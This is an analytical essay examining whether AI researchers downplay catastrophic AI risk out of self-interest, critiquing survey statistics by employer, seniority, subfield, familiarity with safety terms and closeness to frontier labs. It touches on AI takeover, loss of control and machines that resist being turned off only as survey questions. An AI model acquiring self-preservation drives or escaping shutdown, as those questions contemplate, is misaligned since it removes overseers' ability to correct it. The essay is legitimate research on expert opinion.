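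The surveys' recruitment methods narrow the difference further. Four of the five mainly invited people who had published research papers. The NLP survey advertised on Twitter and mailing lists, but its results cover only people with at least two recent papers in the field. All five therefore mostly cover the company researchers who most resemble academics. Among the industry respondents to the NLP survey, 62% described their job as "publication-oriented". Engineers who work on commercial products and rarely publish may have more money at stake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may underrepresent these engineers. O'Donovan and colleagues expect company researchers to become harder to reach as commercial secrecy increases.

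Field's survey made respondents choose whether they were mainly academics, industry researchers or AI safety researchers, so someone who worked on safety at an AI company would probably have chosen the third. This takes some of the most worried people out of the industry group and could make industry researchers look more dismissive than they are. ESPAI and the UCL survey keep such people in the industry group, where their answers could offset those of dismissive colleagues. The industry results are therefore not directly comparable across these surveys.

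Interviews also suggest that frontier companies differ from the rest of industry. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every interviewee at a frontier company had engaged with scenarios where AI takes over AI research, while academics often said they had thought little about them. If that is typical, the people with the largest stake in frontier AI may also be among those who discuss its dangers most. A survey that groups them with bank engineers would not show their bias or their concern.

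## Comparing junior and senior researchers

Comparing researchers by career length could reveal a motive that comparing them by employer would miss. If people resist the thought that their life's work is dangerous, then a professor and a company's chief scientist with thirty years of work each should both resist it.

If defensiveness leads researchers to dismiss AI risk, senior researchers should be less concerned than doctoral students, because they have more work and reputation to disown. A financial motive should have the opposite effect. If governments banned a line of research tomorrow, a 64-year-old professor would lose a few years of grants, while a student might lose a forty-year career. Someone who believes in both motives can therefore explain any result, as with the comparison between employers.

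Job security also affects the comparison, mainly by changing what people are willing to say. A tenured professor can call the field dangerous without losing their job, while a student who needs a supervisor's reference may stay quiet. Senior researchers could therefore sound more worried in public even if the two groups privately agreed. Anonymous surveys should remove most of this difference, so they are a better guide here than public statements.

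### Seniority in ESPAI

Grace and colleagues split some of their respondents into four groups by time in the field, and again by citation count. Neither measure had a significant effect on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

That result concerns when researchers expect such machines, and a researcher can expect them by 2035 and still think them harmless. But it is relevant to one common argument for dismissing the risk, that the danger is too far off to matter. If senior researchers used that argument more than junior ones, they should have given later dates. However, each group had only 36 to 65 people, so comparing the top group with the bottom one would reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

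The evidence on risk itself is in a table in AI Impacts' summary page for the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and in the later journal version. The table gives the share of each group that put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Among all respondents, the share was 57.8%.

| Measure of seniority | Lowest cut-off | Middle cut-off | Highest cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
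| At least 100, 1,000 or 10,000 citations | 62.3% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018, 2013 or 2003 | 58.8% | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| At least 5, 10 or 20 years in current field | 54.4% | 51.4% | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is fair for the first two rows. Authors with at least 100 citations were more concerned than respondents as a whole, so those with fewer than 100 must have been less concerned, the opposite of what the identity motive predicts. The PhD figures are nearly the same for every group except the oldest.

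By contrast, concern falls at each step as years in the field increase. The table understates the drop because its groups overlap, so someone with 25 years in the field counts in all three columns. The median respondent had spent five years in their main area. If half of all respondents had at least five years and 54.4% of that half were concerned, about 61% of those with less than five years must have been. The gap between these newcomers and people with 20 years or more would then be about 13 percentage points.

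A 13-point gap would matter if it were real, but the table gives no group sizes, and the groups were probably small. The timing results by years in the field cover only 208 of the 1,714 people who answered the timing question. If the same fraction applies here, the bottom row covers about 330 people. If 40 of them had at least 20 years in the field, the 95% confidence interval for their 48% would run from about 33% to 63%, and the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors. A survey of this size would reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more.

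The citation groups were no larger. The timing results by citation count cover 229 people, which suggests the citation data come from the random sample of 369 respondents whose public records the team looked up. Few of these can have had 10,000 citations. Nine out of sixteen would produce the published 56.3% for that group, and if the group was that small, one different answer would move the figure by six points.

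The team tested whether traits including PhD start year and citation count were linked to opinions in that sample, but it describes links only for gender and region. With samples this small, the lack of a significant link rules out a large effect of seniority but not a moderate one. Highly cited authors were also less likely to respond, so ESPAI is least informative about the most eminent researchers.

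### Career stage in the NLP survey

The 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers has a better spread of career stages. Of its 327 respondents, 41% were faculty or senior managers, 23% were junior professionals such as postdocs, and 33% were doctoral students. Michael and colleagues had tried to increase the number of senior respondents by sending personal invitations to 568 prolific authors.

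They calculated the correlation between each demographic trait and each answer, then listed the ten strongest. The weakest of the ten, at 0.19, is between belonging to an underrepresented minority and agreeing that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. No career stage is on the list, so the correlation between any career stage and answers to that question can't have been much stronger than 0.19.

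About a third of respondents were in the student group and 36% of all respondents agreed, so the correlation limit of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of roughly 19 percentage points between students and the rest. Career stage could have made a difference of 15 points without appearing on the list.

A gap between students and senior people would also have been hard to interpret, because nearly all the doctoral students were in universities, while about a quarter of the senior group were managers rather than faculty. Comparing the two groups is therefore partly a comparison of academia and industry.

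Another result is some evidence against the idea that senior researchers defend the field. Michael and colleagues looked for clusters of answers that tended to occur together. In one cluster, having at least 21 publications went with the views that most research in the field is of dubious scientific value and that much work on explaining models is on the wrong track. People protecting the field's reputation would probably be reluctant to say this. But the pattern is faint, since the cluster accounts for only 4% of the variation in the data, and calling research worthless is different from calling it dangerous. A senior researcher may even dismiss the danger because the work seems so poor.

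### Age, cohort and career stage

Suppose a larger survey confirmed that people with long careers worry less. Three explanations would remain, and only one of them involves defensiveness.

Junior and senior researchers differ in age, cohort and career stage. Older people may care less about a disaster they don't expect to live to see, or may have heard more predictions of doom that came to nothing. Cohort means the period in which someone trained. A researcher who started in the early 1990s learned the subject when neural networks were out of favour and grand promises about AI had recently failed, while one who started in 2020 has seen little except rapid progress. The defensiveness hypothesis is about career stage, which covers a researcher's post, reputation and years already invested.

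In a single survey, age, period of training and years invested in the field are correlated. Someone who began a PhD in 1988 and answered in 2023 was probably about 60, had trained before deep learning became dominant, and had invested 35 years in the field. That person's answer doesn't show which of these factors influenced it.

Repeating the survey helps less than one might hope. In the invented example below, 55% of people who started their PhDs in 2013 are concerned in 2016, compared with 45% of those who started in 2003. The other columns show what a second survey would find in 2026.

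| PhD started | 2016 | 2026, if cohort is the cause | 2026, if career stage is the cause | 2026, if career stage is the cause and everyone's concern rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 45% | 45% | 35% | 45% |
| 2013 | 55% | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 2023 | – | 65% | 55% | 65% |

The second survey would separate cohort from career stage if nothing else had changed since the first. But if progress in AI made everyone more worried in the meantime, the two explanations could produce the same figures. ChatGPT, which came out after ESPAI first ran in 2016, could have had that effect on its own.

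It is more useful to compare people of similar age who have spent different lengths of time in the field. A physicist who moved into machine learning at 50 is as old as a lifelong machine learning professor but has far less invested in the field. The ESPAI table allows a rough version of this comparison because it has matching cut-offs for PhD start year and years in the field. Among people who had started a PhD at least 20 years earlier, 54.7% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48.0% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. The ten-year and five-year cut-offs show gaps of 7 and 4 percentage points in the same direction.

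We would expect this result if investment in a field lowers concern and age doesn't. It is the most suggestive result on seniority in favour of the hypothesis, but it is still weak. The groups overlap, so the three gaps are nearly one gap counted three times. The two rows probably also describe different samples, and the people who reported their years in the field may have been a few points less concerned by chance, whatever their seniority. Even a reliable difference could come from selection, since people who grow worried about a field have a reason to leave it.

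### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Discussions of eminent researchers usually focus on Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. All three were working on neural networks by the late 1980s and continued through years when most of the field had given up on the idea. Few researchers have such similar reputations at stake.

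Bengio and Hinton disagree with LeCun about the risk from AI. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in Science in May 2024, lists Bengio and Hinton first among its 25 authors. Grace and colleagues cite it as one of several examples of prominent people expressing concern that AI poses an existential risk. According to Field's 2025 paper, LeCun's estimate of that risk was effectively zero.

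Two of these three researchers accepted the danger, which refutes an extreme version of the hypothesis, that nobody with so much invested could do so. Bengio dates his change of mind to 2023. He was about as eminent in 2022, which shows that something other than seniority can greatly change a senior researcher's opinion. His reputation may still have delayed the change, as his own account of looking away suggests.

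The three laureates can't show whether eminence raises or lowers concern, because all three are at the top of the field and the anecdote includes no junior researchers to compare them with. Two worried laureates out of three would suggest no effect if most junior researchers were also worried, but would suggest that eminence increases concern if few were.

Three people are also too few to represent even leading researchers. If they were a random sample of that group, two worried people out of three would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 9% to 99%, at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, since writers bring them up because they disagree. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 and is the third author of the Science article, is seldom included in the comparison.

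Bengio took part in a proper sample when he answered ESPAI in 2023, and Grace and colleagues name him in their acknowledgments with his permission. His answer about extremely bad outcomes was one of 2,704, so, like any doctoral student's, it could change the share of concerned researchers by about 0.04 percentage points.

With only three people to compare, one can nearly always find a difference that seems to explain why LeCun's view differs from Hinton's and Bengio's. For example, LeCun worked at Meta for more than a decade while Bengio stayed at a university, which fits the idea that company money encourages dismissal. Hinton spent ten years at Google before he left in 2023, so he fits only if one adds that he was not free to speak until he left. If a yes-or-no trait is equally likely to be present or absent in each person, it has a one in four chance of separating LeCun from both of the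 others. Someone who checks ten unrelated traits has a 94% chance of finding at least one that does.

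## Comparing subfields and familiarity with safety arguments

Researchers with careers of the same length may work on very different things. Comparing language-model researchers with medical statisticians would be a good test, because the defensiveness hypothesis predicts that language-model researchers will worry less, while the knowledge account predicts they will worry more.

The large surveys don't report this comparison, but they have more data on what researchers have read and thought about. People who know the arguments for AI risk tend to be more worried, though there are several possible reasons for that.

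### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one of the oldest surveys, comes closest to comparing subfields. Müller and Bostrom, then both at Oxford, sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their question about long-run outcomes was much the same as the one ESPAI later asked, except that the machines only had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The worst outcome listed was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level.

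| Group | Responses | Existential catastrophe (mean) | Far beyond humans within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% | 60% |
| People at two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 6% | 55% |
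| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% | 50% |

Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups "theoretical" and the last two "technical". The theoretical groups averaged about 22% and the technical ones about 7%, weighted by group size. The paper doesn't give the spread of the answers, but if they varied as much as the answers to ESPAI's extinction question, the gap is about four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

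The labels are misleading. They make the people who build AI seem far less worried than those who theorise about it, which would be good evidence for defensiveness. But according to the same paper, the "vast majority" of the people from the general intelligence conferences did technical work, and they wanted the field to return to building general AI. The hypothesis predicts that they would be reluctant to assign a high probability to catastrophe, since they had committed themselves to the goal that would bring it about, but they gave the highest probability of any group.

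The comparison between the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors fits the hypothesis better. The conference group mostly did no technical work, so it had less to defend, and it gave 18% while the most-cited authors gave 8%. But the groups had only 43 and 29 people, so the gap is probably less than two standard errors. The conference group also wasn't made up mainly of philosophers, since only 20 respondents in the whole survey named philosophy as their main discipline.

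The general intelligence group could have been so worried because it expected more powerful machines, but that doesn't explain the other differences. Respondents from the philosophy conference and the Greek association had similar expectations of machines far beyond humans (60% and 55%), yet the philosophy conference respondents gave three times the probability of catastrophe.

Recruitment may explain some of this. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted the general intelligence conferences, one of which was about the risks. They sent the general intelligence group the questionnaire about ten days afterwards, when attendees had recently heard the arguments. Most people in the other two groups didn't know Müller or Bostrom. The invitation to the most-cited authors also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: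 Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so a sceptic could easily guess what the survey was about.

At least one sceptic refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". He had no career in building AI to protect, which shows that people also dismiss the subject for other reasons. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't responded and got three more answers. They compared these with the earlier answers only on when human-level machines would arrive, so the comparison doesn't show whether non-respondents were less worried.

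Technical researchers already disagreed about AI risk in 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom report that, of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Hardly any of them can have had money at stake in the answer.

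### Research areas in later surveys

Neither ESPAI nor the UCL survey reports views on catastrophic risk by research area. ESPAI's organisers could do so, because they asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but they used the answers to study the speed of progress. If two areas each accounted for a tenth of the respondents, the organisers could reliably detect a gap of about 8 percentage points between them on the general extinction question.

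Grace and colleagues compare authors by where they published. In 2022 they surveyed only authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two machine learning conferences, and in 2023 they added four other venues, including two that cover AI more broadly. In the journal article, they describe authors from the original and added venues as having similar opinions. But the supporting table covers only when AI will reach various milestones, and two of the four added venues also specialise in machine learning, so the table can't show whether subfields differ on risk.

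O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether people's top worries varied with gender, sector, optimism, belief that AGI is inevitable, or belief that the public misunderstands AI, but they did not test research area. The 2022 survey of language researchers can't be used to compare subfields either, because it covered only one and asked a question about catastrophe that the other surveys didn't.

The remaining comparison is Field's, between safety researchers and everyone else. Only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the nine statements, but they differed from academics by about 3.6 standard errors on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The difference is real but not very informative, because worry about AI risk probably led many of them to work on safety.

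Safety researchers and academics gave similar answers on whether advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, averaging 3.71 and 3.35 out of 5. They differed more on whether we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Many academics seem to accept that a machine might develop a drive to preserve itself but doubt that it could stop people from turning it off. A person could disagree with the argument in this way without being ignorant or defensive.

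### What familiarity with a term shows

Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from the AI safety literature.

| Term | Meaning | Had at most heard the name | Knew it well or "a fair amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
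| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or a fair amount. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

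These figures measure vocabulary, which is a rough guide to knowledge. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Much of machine learning consists of roughly this, so many of these people must do it regularly without using the term. Similarly, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation, so some who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" evidently accepted something close to the idea.

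Field found a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated, but this estimate is also imprecise. If about 80 people answered both questions, as the group averages suggest, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.43 to −0.01, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or almost zero.

The safety researchers alone could have produced most of the correlation. They strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, and they presumably knew the term well. If their familiarity averaged midway between "a fair amount" and "well", and familiarity was unrelated to opinion among everyone else, a plausible spread of answers would still give a correlation of about −0.2 across the whole sample.

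The same problem affects the most striking result. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or a fair amount, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. These percentages are consistent with 3 people out of 20 and 27 out of 66. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 is so low that none of them can have agreed. If all seven were among the 20 who knew the term, 3 of the other 13 agreed, or 23%, which is only about 1.2 standard errors below 41%.

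Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the literature than from disagreement with it. His data are compatible with that, but also with no link between unfamiliarity and scepticism outside the safety group. Publishing correlations that exclude the safety researchers would help to settle this.

The paper also reports that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. A sceptic could argue from this that ignorance causes worry, but that argument would be no better than the one about sceptics. It has the same problem with safety researchers, who knew less of the machine learning vocabulary.

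### How much thought people had given the subject

ESPAI's question about prior thought avoids the vocabulary problem. On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little.

The difference may be smaller than it looks. A median of 9% means that at most about half of the group gave 10% or more, compared with about 47% of all respondents across the three versions of the question. Because people favour round numbers such as 5 and 10, a few answers can move the median a lot.

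The same appendix reports a much larger difference that is almost certainly a mistake. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence will have an extremely bad overall impact, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The next table lists a median of 5% for both groups for the same outcome. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, its median must be above 10%, so the tables can't both be right. Grace and colleagues published both tables in the January 2024 preprint and repeated them in the 2025 journal version.

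The totals show that the first table is the wrong one. If its group sizes of 1,113 and 621 were right, about 1,000 people in the two groups would have given more than 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave 10% or more, so almost none of the roughly 970 respondents between the two groups could have done so, which is not believable.

Perhaps someone swapped the column headings and entered 71% where the figure should have been 29%. If so, correcting both errors would make the table fit all the published medians and shrink the gap from 37 points to 5. The anonymised answers could confirm or refute this guess.

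In the second table, people who had thought more gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15% versus 10%) but the same median probability to an extremely bad one.

### Believing that AGI is coming

In the UCL survey, 5% of people who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. That is roughly 95 people compared with 9, if both groups were equally likely to answer the question. People who didn't think AGI was inevitable were more likely to name hype, at 10% compared with 2%.

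Believing in AGI is closer to a premise of the safety arguments than to familiarity with them. Someone who doubts that machines will ever match people has little reason to fear losing control of them, and will probably think that talk of extinction is hype. We would expect both results from people reasoning consistently from different starting points.

A proponent of the defensiveness hypothesis could answer that the motive affects whether researchers believe AGI will come at all, since denying it is a convenient way to avoid worrying about it. But a researcher who wanted to feel that their work mattered would have a reason to believe in AGI, so the motive could lead to either belief. O'Donovan and colleagues note that their test shows that the groups differ but not why.

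Accepting the premise makes existential risk somewhat more likely to be a person's main worry, but about 95% of those who accepted it named something else.

### Three ways to read the correlations

If familiarity with safety arguments correlates with concern outside the safety community, the reason could be that ignorance keeps concern low, that worried people are more likely to read about the subject, or that defensive people avoid it.

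If researchers are unconcerned mainly because they know little about AI risk, their concern should rise as they hear more about it. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many prominent scientists signed two well-publicised letters about the dangers of AI. Yet the mean answer to the general extinction question barely moved, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the version about losing control went from 20.5% to 19.4%. Field's short reading passages also had little effect. These results are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, but not strong evidence, because people can learn from news coverage that others are worried without learning why, and ESPAI didn't measure what respondents knew.

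Grace and colleagues note that people may think a lot about AI risk because they are concerned about it. This is clearly true of some safety researchers, who applied for a fellowship in the subject, but it is less clear for the rest of the field, where people also come across the arguments through colleagues, students or the news. Bengio, for example, read Russell's book years before he became seriously worried.

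If researchers avoid reading about AI risk because they find it threatening, they should know less about it than about other topics equally far from their own work. Field's respondents showed no obvious sign of this. More of them hardly knew scalable oversight (58%) and instrumental convergence (63%) than empirical risk minimisation (43%), but empirical risk minimisation is a standard term in their own field. People avoiding a threat might also be expected to know scalable oversight, a way of keeping AI under control, much better than instrumental convergence, a reason to fear that control will fail. The respondents knew it only slightly better.

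Defensive researchers can study the safety arguments and find fault with them instead of avoiding them. They would then count as familiar and unconcerned, which would weaken the correlation between familiarity and concern. So not every version of the motivated dismissal hypothesis predicts a strong correlation.

A one-time survey can't distinguish between the three interpretations, because each can produce the same answers. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 researchers know the safety arguments and 700 don't. Half of the first group (150 people) and 30% of the second (210 people) are concerned, for a total of 360.

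- If ignorance is the cause, 30% of all researchers were concerned at first. Then 300 of them, chosen by chance, read the arguments, which raised the number concerned in that group from 90 to 150.
- If concern is the cause, 360 people were already concerned, and 150 of them read the arguments. So did 150 of the 640 who weren't concerned. Nobody changed their mind.
- If defensiveness is the cause, 400 people are defensive, and none of them has read the arguments. Only 60 of them are concerned. The other 600 are evenly split between concerned and unconcerned, whether or not they have read anything, and half of them have read the arguments.

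The three cases differ only in what would happen if something changed.

| Cause | Concerned now | Concerned if everyone read the arguments | Concerned if nobody were defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 360 | 500 | 360 |
| Concern leads to reading | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Defensiveness | 360 | 360 | 500 |

A larger survey would give the same percentages, and still wouldn't show whether researchers read the safety arguments before or after becoming concerned, or why some never read them. Adjusting for employer, age or seniority wouldn't be enough either, because those variables don't record this information.

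The real cause may also be something the example leaves out. A researcher who becomes convinced that AGI is near may start reading about its risks and worrying about them at the same time. Familiarity and concern would then rise together even if neither affected the other and nobody was defensive. Field's results offer some support for this, because opinions on risk, views on whether AI is a tool or an agent, and preferences about how soon to build AGI tended to go together. One of his respondents, asked about the main misconception in the debate, wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that current language models have no motives of their own. That person seems to have thought about the subject and reached a different view of what AI is, and a question about familiarity can't show whether wishful thinking played a part.

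## Comparing researchers by closeness to frontier work

Comparing researchers by how close they are to frontier work should distinguish the rival explanations better than comparing them by employer, seniority or subfield. If the defensiveness hypothesis is right, the people who build the most capable models should be the least concerned. But none of the large surveys has published frontier builders' estimates of catastrophic risk separately. The evidence comes mostly from public statements and from expert panels that include a few laboratory staff.

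### Three kinds of closeness

A researcher can be close to frontier AI by working at a leading laboratory, by working on its most capable models, or by having a financial stake in it. These often don't go together. A biologist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, may never touch a large language model. An engineer at Nvidia, which makes the chips that run these models, may have grown rich from frontier AI without training a model. An academic who tests a new model before its release may know it well but own no shares in the company that developed it.

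Different motives for defensiveness depend on different kinds of closeness to frontier work. Financial bias should affect anyone who owns shares whose value depends on AI, such as an Nvidia engineer with stock or a former OpenAI employee who kept some equity. Discomfort at the thought of having built something terrible should be strongest in people who work on the models, whether or not they own shares.

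Surveys have barely measured how close researchers are to frontier work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues chose ESPAI's respondents by where they had published, and compared industry with academia. The UCL team also compared sectors, and asked how far each person's job involved AI. 75% answered "mostly", but that could include people who use AI in other fields, for example to classify galaxies.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, comes closest to making this comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 76 industry experts, 20 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The survey team found some of its experts through lists of contributors to large language models, and being on such a list is a rough measure of having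 worked on the models. But the groups the team compares are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. None of these surveys has published results by financial stake.

### What insiders said in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure they were under. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

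Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar warnings from nine current and former laboratory staff. One of them, Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called the fear common among peers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calling his own estimate "ridiculously high". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeats a figure Dario Amodei gave in 2025.

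| Person | Position | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | September 2026 | Said he didn't know | "Literal extinction" |
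| Yann LeCun | More than a decade at Meta | Cited in 2025 | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe |

Nobody should average these figures. Amodei's covers outcomes short of extinction, and Hubinger's has a ten-year limit that Nanda's lacks.

OpenAI's leaders have been readier to warn about AI risk than to give numerical estimates of it, and their tone has changed. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked the US Senate for federal licensing. By 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he and other OpenAI leaders were again warning about the risks in September 2026. Altman had the same job throughout, so his public tone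 is a poor guide to how that job affects his beliefs.

There is less evidence from Meta. Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by frontier staff, but did not say how likely they were.

### Why these statements may mislead

Many people took Hubinger's post for marketing. Axios points out that it came weeks before his employer, Anthropic, was due to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic didn't know how to control superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find out, which is unlikely to attract investors. Such a statement also invites regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was already arranging a briefing for other senators.

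Hubinger's colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he would still do so after the share sale. Thomas loses nothing by making the offer until someone can accept it, so it shows little about how money affects him. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity because he gave up a job.

Hiring is a bigger source of bias here than marketing. Hubinger's job is to make AI safe, and Alex Turner, another of Zeteo's nine, worked at Google DeepMind on how to stop AI from killing everyone. Most people who take such jobs were presumably already worried about AI risk. Coxon is more informative on this point too, because he trained the models. Even so, we can't tell from nine people who chose to post what share of their several thousand colleagues agree with them.

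Secrecy and caution, by contrast, probably make researchers sound less worried in public than they are. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. TechSpot (2026) also reports his impression that senior employees were more worried, the opposite of what the identity motive predicts, though this is one man's account of his colleagues. Silence doesn't prove a lack of worry either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) notes that leaders of the Chinese company DeepSeek don't discuss extreme risks, but also that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval.

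A more useful comparison in the same document is between Google DeepMind's leaders, who regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews in mid-2025, and the leaders of Google, its parent, who did not. Both groups profit from Google's success, so a financial motive alone doesn't explain the difference. MacKenzie's trough seems to fit better, since the calmer leaders are one step removed from the work, but Google's executives also have more shareholders and advertisers to reassure.

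Resignations over safety reduce the share of worried researchers among those who remain. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40 of a laboratory's 100 model builders are worried and 10 of those 40 resign. The worried share falls from 40% to 33% without anyone changing their mind. A survey taken afterwards would find less concern at the frontier, and a proponent of the motivated-dismissal explanation could mistake that for defensiveness.

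### Experts and outsiders in the 2022 tournament

Panels avoid some of these problems because their organisers choose whom to invite and ask everyone the same question. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts on various threats and 80 superforecasters, who had exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. They debated in several stages, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The table gives median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

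| By | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |

The AI experts' estimate for 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. If a career in AI made people dismiss the risk, and the groups were otherwise alike, the experts should have given the lower estimate. Distance from the technology doesn't explain the results either, because the public and the superforecasters were both outsiders and their estimates differed by a factor of five.

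However, only about 29 AI experts answered, and knowing about AI risk is different from building models. People also tend to specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. The tournament's nuclear specialists likewise gave extinction through nuclear war a higher probability than the superforecasters did. Individual estimates also varied enormously around the medians. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero.

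In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, at 0.12%. This gap is far larger than the one in the tournament because the organisers recruited people for their disagreement, so it doesn't measure how far insiders and outsiders typically differ.

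### The LEAP panel

LEAP is newer and larger, with 339 experts in its first three rounds. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four professional groups were small and rarely statistically significant. But those rounds were about the speed and effects of AI progress, so the result doesn't show that the groups agree about catastrophe. The 20 people from the five leading companies are also too few for a good comparison. Comparing them with the other 319 experts would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.65 standard deviations, more than twice the minimum detectable gap for the toxicologists.

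Staff at the companies behind the most computationally demanding models also responded less often, at roughly 40% of the rate of other invitees. They made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. By contrast, people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on AI risk, responded at more than twice the rate of others. They made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties.

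The team corrected for both imbalances by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and its overall results hardly changed. But this weighting doesn't correct for any differences between the laboratory staff who answered and those who didn't. If worried staff were more likely to respond, doubling the weight of laboratory respondents would increase the effect of that bias on the overall results.

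In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median expert estimates of 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 5% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. The institute's summary combines all the experts, so it can't be used to compare laboratory staff with the rest.

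These forecasts suggest an innocent reason for insiders to be more worried. By the panel's figures, someone who has used unreleased models and expects rapid progress would see about five times as much risk as someone who expects slow progress. But that can't fully explain Hubinger's estimate. He gave a more than 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade, while the panel, even assuming rapid progress, gave a 5% chance by 2050 of a disaster that might kill only one person in ten.

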